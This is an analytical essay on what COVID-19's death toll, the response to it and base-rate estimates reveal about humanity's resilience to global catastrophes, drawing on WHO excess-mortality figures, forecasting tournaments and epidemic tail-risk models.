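# COVID-19 as evidence about global catastrophic risk: what the pandemic shows about humanity's capacity to respond and recover

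## The claim to be tested and the terms it needs

COVID-19 is the disease caused by a coronavirus named SARS-CoV-2. Doctors in the Chinese city of Wuhan noticed a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in December 2019, and within a few weeks Chinese scientists had published the genome of a new virus. The World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020 and began calling the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March. By the end of March, governments across much of the world had closed schools and borders, and many had ordered people to stay at home. Britain began vaccinating the public in December 2020, eleven months after the genome was published. Excess deaths are deaths from all causes above the number expected without the pandemic. According to WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026), they peaked at 10.4 million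 in 2021, when the Delta variant spread, and fell to 3.3 million in 2023, for a total of 22.1 million over four years. WHO ended the emergency on 5 May 2023, though the virus continued to circulate.

People draw opposite lessons from this history. One argument is that a global pandemic hit humanity, and humanity responded and recovered, so severe threats are unlikely to end humanity. The premises are roughly true if their terms are used loosely. The problems are how much each term covers and whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

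On the opposite reading, COVID-19 was an easy test and institutions failed it, which bodes ill for a hard one. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, had just published a book on threats to humanity's whole future when the pandemic reached Europe and the United States. A reporter spoke to him in early March 2020 and again once the pandemic was under way. In Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic*, the reporter gives Ord's view that the virus was no plausible existential threat, and adds the reporter's own judgment that "we have fumbled the response". Ord's remarks support that judgment. He said that humanity learns mostly by trial and error, and that this works only while people still feel the effects of the last error, which may mean a couple of election cycles or sometimes a few generations. A once-in-a-century event falls outside that span, so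 governments lose the political will to pay for defences even when experts have predicted the event, as they had predicted a pandemic. In April Ord told Gronlund (2020), in *Toby Ord*, that strong early action "would have been worth trillions of dollars".

Ord sounded more hopeful in a later interview, where he took the lockdowns and the public support for them as grounds for confidence that "when the stakes are high we can take decisive action". The passage is quoted in *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, a post published on the forum LessWrong a few months into the pandemic. The post combines the two readings, concluding that governments planned badly, and that they and their citizens then reacted late but more forcefully than its author had expected.

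The two readings don't contradict each other, because they use different standards. "Fumbled" compares what governments did with what they could have done. The optimistic claim requires only that the response be good enough for humanity to survive, so a government can fail badly by the first standard and still meet the second. Both readings depend on COVID-19 being a fair sample of how humanity would handle something much worse.

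A narrower conclusion, that a natural pandemic is very unlikely to be the primary cause of human extinction, does not depend on evidence from COVID-19. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, reports that researchers hold this view, and knows of no credible work that describes a plausible way for such a pandemic to cause extinction. The disease would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise nearly everyone it reached. The claim under test is much broader, because "severe threats" also includes engineered pathogens, nuclear war and artificial intelligence.

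### How large a global catastrophe is

Writers on these risks use "global catastrophe" for events of very different sizes. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an early collection of essays on the subject, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) used it for events that do serious damage on a global scale. They counted any event that kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars, such as an influenza pandemic, even if some region escapes unharmed. They excluded an earthquake that kills 10,000 people or costs 10 billion dollars, and deliberately left the line between these two sizes vague.

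Readers soon turned the upper marker into a threshold. Baum (2009), reviewing the book for the journal *Risk Analysis*, gave the definition as "roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damages or more". Later writers often set the threshold far higher. ÓhÉigeartaigh lists the 10 million figure beside the Global Challenges Foundation's threshold of 10% of the world's population. With about 7.8 billion people alive in 2020, that is about 780 million deaths, or 78 times the older figure.

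COVID-19 falls between the two. Its 22.1 million excess deaths are about twice the lower mark and about one thirty-fifth of the higher one, or 0.3% of humanity. (On the 7.0 million deaths that countries reported as COVID-19, it would not reach even the lower mark, so the choice of count matters too.)

The choice of definition also changes which historical events count as global catastrophes. Using a threshold of 10 million deaths, Bostrom and Cirkovic listed both world wars, the Taiping Rebellion, the 1918 influenza and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward, and they called the list very partial. Almost nothing qualifies if the threshold is 10% of humanity. In *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about his book of the same name, Ord offered the Black Death as the one case that may qualify. It killed between a quarter and a half of the people in Europe and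 perhaps one in ten worldwide. The 1918 influenza reached nearly every part of the globe but killed only a few percent of humanity, so it falls below the threshold.

From here on, "global catastrophe" is meant in the strict sense of an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within a few years. This sense suits the question better because the claim is about threats that might end humanity, and a loss of 0.3% of humanity is far from that. By this standard, COVID-19 was an enormous disaster but not a global catastrophe.

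Arguments from COVID-19 to global catastrophic risk go wrong when the size of the event changes between premise and conclusion. An example is "We came through a global catastrophe in 2020, so we would come through the next one." The premise is about an event that killed 0.3% of humanity, while the conclusion is about one that would kill 10% or more. The inference might still be good, but it needs a supporting argument.

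Any argument from past events also needs the terms "reference class" and "base rate". A reference class is the set of past events treated as similar enough to a possible future event to estimate its likelihood or course. A base rate is the average number of events in that class per year. Bostrom and Cirkovic illustrate base rates with asteroids: if good, long records show an average of one impact per thousand years, with no trend or cycle, the chance of an impact next year is about 0.1%. The two definitions of global catastrophe give very different reference classes, one with dozens of events and one with a single doubtful event. The class for human extinction is empty, so anyone who reasons about extinction from experience has to use smaller events as stand-ins, and COVID-19 is one candidate.

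### What counts as permanent

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". He describes that potential as the set of all futures that people could still bring about. Extinction would reduce the set to one future, in which humans make no more choices. A permanent collapse of civilization would leave only a few bad futures, as would a political or economic order that kept everyone in misery forever.

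*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes three existential endpoints. Extinction means no humans remain alive. Irreversible collapse means civilization has permanently lost the capacities it needs. Permanent disempowerment means people survive but have lost both their influence over what happens and any means of regaining it. A death toll alone cannot show whether an event was existential, because humanity is not extinct if a small group survives, and a disempowered humanity might number in the billions.

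Greaves argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that extinction counts as an existential catastrophe only if it is premature, since humanity will die out eventually in any case, if only because the universe will run down. An existential catastrophe is therefore premature human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects.

The word "recovered" is so important in the claim being tested because an existential catastrophe is permanent. Nobody can recover from one or, as Bostrom and Cirkovic point out, learn from one, so trial and error, which Ord described as humanity's usual way of learning, cannot work.

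### From catastrophe to permanent loss

How likely a global catastrophe is and how likely humanity would be to recover from one are separate questions, and a simple identity keeps them apart. Let Q, the recovery probability, be the chance that, given a global catastrophe, humanity avoids a permanent loss. Then

P(permanent loss through catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q)

This is the rule that the probability of two things both happening is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a global catastrophe this century is 10%. If Q is 0.99, the chance of permanent loss by this route is 0.10 × 0.01, or 0.1%. If Q is 0.9, it is 0.10 × 0.1, or 1%. Most people would say in either case that humanity would probably recover, so "probably" is too imprecise to distinguish between two risks when one is ten times as large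 as the other.

A single Q also averages over very different events. Suppose that nine in ten global catastrophes are of a common kind, from which humanity recovers with probability 0.999, and the rest are of a worse kind, from which it recovers with probability 0.9. The average chance of permanent loss, given a catastrophe, is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109, so Q is about 0.989. More than nine tenths of that risk comes from the rare, worse kind. Under these assumptions, we should expect a run of successful recoveries from the common kind, and we would learn very little from it about which kind poses most of the risk.

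COVID-19 bears on Q only indirectly, because Q is conditional on a global catastrophe and the pandemic was not one in the strict sense. An optimist who cites the pandemic has to extrapolate from recovery after losing 0.3% of humanity to recovery after losing 10% or 50%.

Because of the words "through catastrophe", the identity leaves out permanent loss without a prior catastrophe, such as a gradual loss of human influence to AI systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats that case as a separate branch of the probability.

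### Three capacities behind the word "resilience"

People who say that the pandemic showed humanity's resilience may mean that humanity can prevent disasters, stop them growing or recover from them. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) treats these as separate layers of defence, called prevention, response and resilience. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe starts. Response lowers the chance that it grows to a scale that might threaten civilization. Resilience, in this narrower sense, lowers the chance that a catastrophe of that scale ends in extinction. It depends on factors such as how widely people are scattered, how isolated some groups are and how much food some of them have stored.

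Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the probability of extinction from a given risk as p = c × g × e, where c is the chance that the risk gets past prevention, g the chance that it then gets past response, and e the chance that it then gets past resilience. Suppose c = 0.5, g = 0.2 and e = 0.01. The chance of a global catastrophe is then c × g, or 10%, and the chance of extinction is 0.1%. Halving any one factor halves the probability of extinction, so they advise asking which factor a given budget could halve the most times. Their e covers only extinction, while 1 − Q in the identity above also covers permanent collapse and disempowerment, so 1 − Q is at least as large as e.

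COVID-19 tested these layers very unevenly. Prevention failed, since the virus escaped control and spread around the world. Response is harder to judge. Lockdowns and vaccines may have saved a great many lives, but even without them the virus was too mild for infections alone to cause a global catastrophe. *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* estimates that around 2% of infected people would die if hospitals could not cope at all. At that rate, about 156 million people would have died if everyone on Earth had caught the virus, which is a fifth of the strict threshold of 10% of humanity. The actual death toll was far below that threshold. The pandemic did not test the last layer, because no country had to rebuild from a remnant of survivors.

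The speed of the vaccines is therefore evidence about response, even when someone offers it as proof of resilience. It may be good evidence for estimating g, but it gives no reason to change the estimate of e.

The layers are not fully independent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that restrictions on movement during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment, so a stronger response could weaken resilience. One disaster can also weaken the defences against the next. Their example is the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two airliners collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had sent extra planes there, and the congestion forced controllers to give up the usual separation between taxiing and take-off. Q is therefore likely to be lower for a world already dealing with another disaster.

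Testing the claim starts with how severe COVID-19 was, by which count and compared with what. The next step is to choose a reference class and derive the base rate from it. "Responded" covers how people and governments reacted, whether countries that had prepared did better, and how much the outcome depended on when vaccines arrived. "Recovered" covers what came back, what did not, and whether governments learned from the experience. Only after settling these questions can one ask whether this kind of recovery lowers the estimated risk of extinction, and how far the answer applies to engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence.

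## Measuring how severe COVID-19 was

The toll of 22.1 million is an estimate, because much of the world keeps poor records of who dies and why. About 61 million people died in 2023, and according to WHO, countries reported a cause of death for only about a third of them. Counts of COVID-19 deaths have further gaps. Our World in Data's *Excess mortality during the Coronavirus pandemic (COVID-19)*, a guide to these statistics, notes that some countries counted only deaths in hospitals, and that others required a positive test. Excess deaths avoid these problems because they need no diagnosis. For a given country and month,

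excess deaths = deaths that occurred − deaths expected without the pandemic

Both terms on the right are uncertain.

### The expected baseline

Nobody can observe how many people would have died without the pandemic, so statisticians project the number from earlier years, usually 2015 to 2019. The simplest method is to average those years. In a country with a growing or ageing population, deaths rise a little every year, so the average is too low and some ordinary deaths are counted as pandemic deaths. For this reason, Our World in Data replaced the five-year average with a regression that projects both the trend and the seasonal pattern.

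More elaborate models can introduce errors of their own. Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022) explain in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* that they first estimated 195,000 excess deaths in Germany for 2020 and 2021. An adjustment for supposedly unregistered deaths had raised the German counts for 2016 to 2018, which made 2019 look like a dip. The flexible curve they fitted carried that dip forward into the pandemic, which lowered the expected deaths. When they used the unadjusted counts and a straight line, the estimate fell to 122,000.

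Nepomuceno, Klimkin and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Excess Mortality due to the COVID‐19 Pandemic*, estimated excess mortality in 26 countries while varying the baseline method, the number of earlier years used, the time unit and the mortality index. These choices changed the estimates substantially and altered the countries' ranking, so a small difference between two countries' estimates is weak evidence that one had a higher toll.

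### Countries without death records

Much of the world also lacks complete counts of actual deaths. Msemburi and colleagues had monthly national death counts for 100 of WHO's 194 member states, and for only 6 of the 47 in its African region. For most of the others, they used a statistical model to estimate deaths from indicators such as reported COVID-19 deaths, the share of tests that came back positive, the strictness of restrictions, temperature, national income and rates of diabetes. For India, they scaled up from data for 17 of its 36 states and territories and estimated 4.74 million excess deaths, with a range of 3.31 to 6.45 million. That was almost a third of their world total, and the uncertainty about India alone could move the total by more than a million in either direction.

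Countries without death records differ systematically from countries with them. The Economist's *The pandemic's true death toll*, which presents a model separate from WHO's, notes that most of its data come from rich and middle-income countries and that the patterns there may not hold in poor ones. Survey data from Sierra Leone allow a rough check of WHO's model. *High SARS-CoV-2 seroincidence but low excess COVID mortality in Sierra Leone* uses them to estimate about 6,900 excess deaths among people over 30 from 2020 to 2022 (range 1,500 to 15,000). WHO's model had given 7,900 for all ages in 2020 and 2021 (range 480 to 15,700). The central estimates are close, but the ranges are so wide that this could easily be luck.

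### Indirect deaths

Excess deaths include deaths of people the virus never infected. Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, describes how the statisticians Ariel Karlinsky and Dmitry Kobak divide excess deaths into five parts: deaths directly from COVID-19, deaths from failures of overloaded medical systems, changes in deaths from other natural causes, changes in deaths from unnatural causes such as accidents and overdoses, and deaths from extreme events such as wars and heatwaves. Some of these parts can be negative because, for example, distancing suppressed influenza as well as COVID-19. Karlinsky and Kobak therefore suggest that, at least in developed countries, excess deaths are a reasonable lower bound on deaths from the virus itself.

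The restrictions probably did not cause most of the excess deaths. Msemburi and colleagues point out that excess mortality was low in places where the virus spread little, such as Australia and New Zealand. Both countries had imposed strict rules, so the rules alone did not produce a large death toll there. But their hospitals never filled with COVID-19 patients, so their experience doesn't show how many people elsewhere died for lack of treatment. An estimate cited in *Mixed effects modelling of excess mortality and COVID-19 lockdowns in Thailand* attributes 83% of excess deaths in the United States in 2020 to direct effects of the pandemic and 17% to indirect ones. WHO gives indirect deaths a larger role worldwide in 2021. In a passage quoted in Down To Earth's *COVID-19* (2026), it links that year's gap between excess and reported deaths to both strained health care and under-reporting.

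### The estimates compared

WHO's figures from May 2026 show deaths 6.2% above the expected level in 2020 and 17.9% above it in 2021. The 10.4 million excess deaths in 2021 imply about 58 million expected deaths a year, and 6.2% of that is about 3.6 million excess deaths in 2020. Subtracting the deaths for 2020 and 2021, and the 3.3 million for 2023, from the four-year total leaves about 4.8 million for 2022.

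An older WHO estimate still circulates widely. Global Issues' *Nearly 15 million deaths directly or indirectly linked to COVID-19* (2022) reports it as 14.9 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, with a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million. WHO's newer estimate of 22.1 million is higher only because it covers two more years. For 2020 and 2021 alone, the new figures add up to about 14.0 million, slightly less than the older estimate.

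The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle, estimated 18.2 million excess deaths for the same two years, with a range of 17.1 to 19.6 million. IHME's researchers had death records from 74 countries, according to *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic*. They combined six baseline models, giving more weight to those that had predicted held-out data well, and used a statistical model to estimate excess deaths in the missing countries. WHO's older range lies entirely below IHME's. Each range allows for error within one set of methods but doesn't allow enough for the chance that the methods are wrong, so the real uncertainty is wider than either range. According to Our World in Data, The Economist's model gives a total two to four times the reported deaths, which would be 14 to 28 million based on 7.0 million reported deaths.

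These estimates differ by millions, but none is close to the reported 7.0 million deaths. Using reported deaths is probably the most common error in arguments about the pandemic's severity, and it distorts comparisons between countries and years as well as the total. Msemburi and colleagues found that excess deaths were about equal to reported deaths in Tunisia, 12 times as high in Egypt and more than 20 times as high in Algeria. The gap also grew over time, and WHO found nearly one additional death for every reported death in 2020 and about nine by 2023, when many countries had stopped testing widely. Reported deaths therefore make it seem that Algeria was hit lightly and that the pandemic had almost disappeared by 2023. A low death toll for a place or year with little testing is a sign that the figure counts only reported deaths.

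### The toll as a share of humanity

The 22.1 million deaths were 0.28% of the 7.8 billion people alive in 2020. A toll of 1% would be about 3.5 times as large, and one of 10% about 35 times as large. Other estimates of the toll are also far below 10%. Reported deaths were 0.09% of the population, and the top of The Economist's range is 0.36%, which would have to be about 28 times as large to reach 10%.

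| Pandemic | Share of humanity killed | Same share of 7.8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza, 2009 | 0.005% | 0.4 million |
| Influenza, 1968 | 0.03% | 2 million |
| Influenza, 1957 | 0.04% | 3 million |
| COVID-19, 2020–2023 | 0.28% | 22 million |
| Influenza, 1918 | about 1% to 5.6% | 75 to 440 million |
| Black Death | about 5% to 10%, perhaps more | 390 to 780 million, perhaps more |

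The shares for the three later influenza pandemics come from Msemburi and colleagues, who estimate that the 1918 influenza killed 1.0% of the world's population, equivalent to 75 million deaths in the 2020 population. Published estimates of the 1918 toll run from about 17 million to 100 million deaths out of roughly 1.8 billion people, so 1.0% is at the low end. Ord's "few percent" is higher. Many countries kept few records then, so nobody is likely to narrow the range much.

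The death toll of the Black Death is even harder to measure because no country took a census, so historians work from tax rolls, church registers and estate accounts. If Europe had roughly 80 million people in the 1340s and the world roughly 400 million, Ord's estimate that a quarter to a half of Europeans died implies 20 to 40 million deaths in Europe, or 5% to 10% of humanity. Whether the Black Death reached the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe depends on the true share of Europeans who died and on deaths in the Middle East, North Africa and Asia, where the evidence is thinner.

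Comparing pandemics by total deaths obscures how much their severity differed. COVID-19's 22.1 million deaths exceed the lowest estimate for 1918 and the low figure for the Black Death in Europe, so a list ranked by total deaths might place the three close together. As a share of the people alive at the time, the 1918 influenza was at least three times as deadly as COVID-19, and the Black Death was roughly 18 to 35 times as deadly. Readers can easily spot this error because the comparison gives no population figures.

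### Infection fatality rate and age

The infection fatality rate is the share of infected people who die of the infection. It is lower than the share of confirmed cases who die, because many infected people never take a test. Researchers estimate it by using surveys of antibodies in the blood to count infections. The rate also varies with the quality of medical care and the age of the people infected. The Economist's estimates of how many people had caught the virus show how rough such figures are. It divides each country's excess deaths by an age-adjusted fatality rate, which for some countries gives more infections than people. Reinfection could explain this, but a more likely reason is that the method uses too low a fatality rate for poor countries, because it assumes the quality of treatment available in rich countries.

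The risk of death from COVID-19 rises exponentially with age. Early estimates for unvaccinated people in rich countries were roughly 0.01% at age 25, 0.4% at 55 and 15% at 85, so the risk doubled with about every six years of age. *COVID-19 Mortality and Progress Toward Vaccinating Older Adults* found that people aged 60 and over accounted for more than 80% of COVID-19 deaths in rich, middle-income and poor countries alike.

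The concentration of deaths among older people limits what we can learn from the pandemic about the collapse of civilization. Most of the people who grow food, run power stations and drive lorries are under 60. If four fifths of the 22.1 million excess deaths were among the billion or so people aged 60 and over, about 1.7% of that group died. The remaining 4.4 million deaths were spread over about 6.75 billion younger people, or roughly 0.07%. At that rate, a power company with 1,000 employees under 60 would have lost, on average, fewer than one of them in four years, whereas a pandemic that killed 10% of people at every age would kill 100.

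Far more workers were absent because of illness, quarantine and closures than died, and essential services mostly coped. Nearly all of the absent workers returned, usually within weeks. COVID-19 is therefore evidence about how well power, food and transport services function when many workers are temporarily absent, but it provides little evidence about what happens when many of them die, or when the rest refuse to come in because the job might kill them. The 1918 influenza is a somewhat better guide because it killed unusually many people in their twenties and thirties.

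Because of the age pattern, COVID-19 ranks even further below the 1918 influenza in years of life lost than the shares in this report's table suggest. Madden cites a standard life table in which a death at age 20 means about 69 lost years of life and a death at 80 means about 13.

### How the response shaped the toll

The death toll of 0.28% depended on how many people caught the virus, how many of those died, and how many others died because of the disruption. The actions of governments and citizens affected all three, so the figure doesn't measure only how dangerous the virus was, though people often treat it that way. Msemburi and colleagues estimate that deaths in Peru in 2020 and 2021 were 97% above the expected level, while Australia, Japan and New Zealand had little excess mortality. Age explains little of such differences. Madden compared 32 countries and found that adjusting for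 age barely changed their ranking, though the sample contains few poor countries. Policy may not explain all of the rest, because population density, customs and the variants in circulation also differed.

How severe COVID-19 appears can depend heavily on the date of measurement. *Global health 2050* estimates that deaths in Vietnam were 0.3% above the expected level in 2020 and 21% above it in 2021, so the country's toll at the end of the first year would have made the virus look almost harmless. Vaccines, by contrast, lowered measured severity from 2021 onwards by making infections less deadly.

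Optimists sometimes use the low death toll twice, as proof that the virus was mild and as proof that humanity responded well. But the more lives the response saved, the more dangerous the virus must have been, and if the virus could never have killed many more people, the low toll is little evidence of a good response. How much the response lowered the toll depends on how many people would have died without it, which nobody knows. The LessWrong post's 2% fatality rate implies 156 million deaths, about seven times the actual toll. That rate is probably too high for a world population with a median age of about 30, so the true multiple is likely to be smaller.

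## Choosing the reference class and setting a base rate

The claim under test is about threats that could kill far more people than COVID-19 did. The choice of reference class can change the base rate for such threats more than tenfold.

### Three classes and their rates

The longest record covers all known epidemics. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 72 that each killed at least 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19, and gives the world population at the time of each. By its figures, six killed more than 1% of humanity, at a pace of at least 1% per five years: the Antonine Plague in the Roman Empire, the Plague of Justinian, the Black Death, two epidemics in sixteenth-century Mexico, and the 1918 influenza. Six such events in the 2,448 years to 2019 give a base rate of about 0.25% a year.

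This class contains several large events, but its data are poor. The list has no epidemics between 737 and 1331, almost certainly because records were lost. The death tolls are also very uncertain. Cirillo and Taleb put the Black Death at 137.5 million deaths, or 35% of humanity, several times the share that Ord's estimate for Europe implies. Some of these disasters could hardly happen again. The Mexican epidemics struck people whom Europeans had only just reached, and no large population is so isolated today. Without the two Mexican epidemics, the rate falls to 0.16%.

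A second reference class includes only pandemics since the arrival of modern medicine. REPPARE's *When models and reality clash* (2024), a report from a research project at the University of Leeds, argues that data from before antibiotics inflate estimates of today's risk. Most deaths in the 1918 influenza probably came from bacterial infections that followed the virus, and doctors can now treat those. That is a good reason to expect a lower rate, but antibiotics don't work against the virus itself, and COVID-19 killed millions of people who had access to them.

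The record since 1945 is too short to show whether medicine has lowered the rate of very large pandemics. No epidemic from 1946 to 2019 killed 1% of humanity within five years, so the estimated rate is zero, which cannot be right. If the true rate were 0.3% a year, there would still be an 80% chance of seeing no such event in 74 years. Even at 4% a year, the chance would be about 5%.

Because the historical record is short, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues use simulations in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*. They model how hypothetical influenza viruses and coronaviruses would spread given present-day travel and medicine, producing 100,000 versions of the next year. A pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 starts in 2% to 3% of them. REPPARE, which reviewed an earlier version of this work, objects that the model's average of 2.5 million deaths a year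 comes mainly from simulated pandemics that kill 23 million people or more, and that no pandemic that large has occurred since antibiotics were introduced. But REPPARE counts about 7 million deaths from COVID-19, while WHO's estimate of 22.1 million excess deaths would put the pandemic close to that size. The objection is stronger for the largest simulated pandemics, which nobody can check against data. Madhav and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions about how people behave might fail in an extreme pandemic, so the outcome could be better or worse than the model predicts.

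The third class includes every disaster that killed a given share of humanity, whatever the cause. It suits the broad claim about "severe threats", because wars and famines also test whether societies recover. By the usual death tolls, three to five events since 1850 each killed more than 1% of humanity: the Taiping Rebellion, the 1918 influenza and the Second World War, with the First World War and the Great Leap famine as borderline cases. The resulting rate helps estimate how often disasters of this size occur, but it shouldn't be used to predict the next pandemic, because most of these disasters began with decisions by governments and armies.

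| Reference class | Events killing over 1% of humanity | Years to 2019 | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemics since 429 BC | 6 | 2,448 | 0.25% |
| Epidemics since 1500 | 3 | 520 | 0.58% |
| Epidemics since 1600 | 1 | 420 | 0.24% |
| Epidemics since 1946 | 0 | 74 | 0%, but compatible with up to 4% |
| All disasters since 1850 | 3 to 5 | 170 | 1.8% to 2.9% |

Moving the start date from 1500 to 1600 more than halves the rate, because it excludes the Mexican epidemics. When someone quotes a base rate without its period and size threshold, readers can't tell whether either could have been chosen to suit the argument. For natural pandemics, the most defensible approach is to calculate a rate from the long historical record and then state how much medicine lowers it, so that others can dispute the adjustment separately.

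### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament took roughly this approach. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-run predictions, and 80 experts, 14 of whom specialised in biological risk. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they debated 59 questions and typically spent dozens of hours on them. Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts, and later exchanged arguments with the other group. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2024 and 2030. They could not reward accuracy on questions about 2100, so they also paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive arguments and correctly predicted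 other participants' forecasts, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains.

One XPT question was about a natural pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the teams usually mentioned base rates between 0.1% and 0.5% a year, most often 0.3% to 0.35%, depending on the period and events they counted. A yearly rate r implies a chance of 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ over n years. For the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, 0.3% a year gives 21% and 0.35% gives 24%, which agrees with the 20% to 24% that several teams derived.

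The final forecasts were much lower.

| Outcome by 2100 from a natural pathogen | Superforecasters (median) | Biorisk experts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Kills more than 1% of humanity within five years | 3.63% | 8.14% |
| Catastrophe: kills at least 10% within five years | 1% | 0.85% |
| Extinction: fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

Forecasters set their estimates below the historical rate mostly because of antibiotics, vaccines, disease surveillance and better general health. One team added that many of the worst epidemics had struck populations with no prior exposure, so a comparable toll today would need a new pathogen. Faster travel, changing land use and an ageing population were among the reasons for a higher estimate, but the teams often did not say how much weight they gave to each.

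The superforecasters' median of 3.63% over 78 years is about 0.05% a year, so they in effect cut the usual base rate six- or sevenfold. The experts' median of 8.14% is about 0.11% a year, a threefold cut. Either could be right, but 74 years without such an event are too few to show whether the rate has fallen sevenfold or not at all, so both groups had to rely on their understanding of medicine.

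The medians for catastrophe and extinction are based on weaker evidence. The organisers feared that open discussion might give people dangerous ideas, so they asked about these outcomes only in surveys before and after the tournament, without written arguments. Only 7 biorisk experts completed the second survey, along with 73 superforecasters. The very low risk estimates may also depend on how the organisers phrased the question. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. This effect is probably smaller for experienced forecasters, but nobody knows by how much.

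The tournament also does not show which group to trust. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially move either side's views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and that a participant's accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk.

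### What COVID-19 adds to the rate

Because COVID-19 killed less than 1% of humanity, it enters the count of 1% events as four more years without one. In the long record, the rate falls from 6 in 2,448 years to 6 in 2,452, or from 0.2451% to 0.2447% a year. Four years without a 1% event have a probability of 98.8% if the true annual rate is the teams' 0.3%, and 99.8% if it is the superforecasters' 0.05%. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should therefore raise the probability of the lower one from 50% to 50.3%. COVID-19 thus provides almost no evidence about how often much larger pandemics occur. Had it killed more than 1% of humanity, the count would have been seven and the estimated rate would have risen by a sixth.

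COVID-19 is stronger evidence about how often pandemics of its own size occur. Between 1900 and 2019, only the 1918 influenza killed as large a share of humanity within a few years, which gives a rate of 1 in 120 years, or 0.8% a year. HIV has killed a larger share, but over decades. Adding COVID-19 makes the rate 2 in 124 years, or 1.6% a year, which roughly doubles the estimate. An optimist who counts COVID-19 as a severe threat that humanity survived should also accept that such threats look more frequent than they did in 2019.

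If pandemics start independently of one another, having just had COVID-19 doesn't make another less likely, though some people treat it as this century's pandemic and assume that the next is decades away. If the chance of a pandemic on the same scale is 2% a year, the chance of another within ten years is 18%.

### How quickly larger pandemics become rarer

Very few pandemics have killed 10% of humanity, so researchers often estimate the frequency of such pandemics by extrapolating from smaller ones. They usually use a power law, in which the probability that an event exceeds size x is proportional to 1/x^α. An event k times as large is then k^α times as rare, so large events become rare more quickly when α is higher.

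A global catastrophe at the 10% threshold would be about 35 times as deadly as COVID-19. Suppose a pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 has a 2% chance of starting each year. The table shows the resulting probability of a global catastrophe for three illustrative exponents.

| Exponent α | How much rarer (35^α) | Average interval | Chance in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 times | 300 years | 29% |
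| 1 | 35 times | 1,750 years | 6% |
| 1.5 | 207 times | 10,000 years | 1% |

Two people can agree on everything about COVID-19, including how often such a pandemic occurs, and still give estimates of the risk of a global catastrophe that differ by a factor of thirty. Their estimates also depend on the exponent that describes how quickly pandemics become rarer as severity increases, which has to come from other data.

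Cirillo and Taleb estimated the exponent from the 25 or so epidemics in their list that killed more than 200,000 people. Their result corresponds to an exponent of 0.62, which would make the event 35 times as large only 9 times as rare. They express the result as its inverse, 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. Two standard errors either way give exponents from about 0.4 to 1.7, so the larger event could be anywhere from 4 to 460 times as rare. The estimate hardly moved when they changed every death toll at random by up to 20%, or when they deleted up to seven epidemics. But the real uncertainty in the death tolls is much larger than 20%, since their own list gives a range of 25 to 100 million deaths for the Plague of Justinian.

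In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues used different data and found a similar exponent, 0.71. They collected records of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, with known death tolls for 182, and left out later ones because vaccines and treatments had changed how epidemics end. They measured intensity, the share of humanity killed per year, instead of total deaths. Applying their exponent loosely to total deaths would make the larger event 12 times as rare.

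They also let the number of epidemics per year vary, since it had changed ninefold over the period. They estimate that epidemics as intense as the 1918 influenza occurred every 91 years on average around 1918, and would occur every 400 years now. For epidemics as intense as COVID-19, the average interval is 59 years, based on deaths reported under the restrictions then in force. If an unrestrained epidemic would have killed eight times as many people, as modelling suggested for some countries, the interval becomes 209 years. Which figure to use depends on whether the reference class is dangerous viruses or high death tolls, a choice people often overlook when they compare recurrence times.

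The main critic of these fits, the physicist Álvaro Corral, fitted a log-normal distribution to Cirillo and Taleb's 72 epidemics in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020). In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, and the tail eventually falls faster than any power law. This distribution fit the data as well as the power law did. The power law was an acceptable fit only for the 21 epidemics with more than about 350,000 deaths, and its exponent kept rising as Corral raised the cut-off, as it would with log-normal data.

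This disagreement makes only a modest difference to the estimated frequency of a global catastrophe. With Corral's fitted values, an epidemic that kills 780 million people is about 14 times as rare as one that kills 22 million, compared with 9 and 12 times under the power laws. The curves differ more at larger death tolls, where there are no data.

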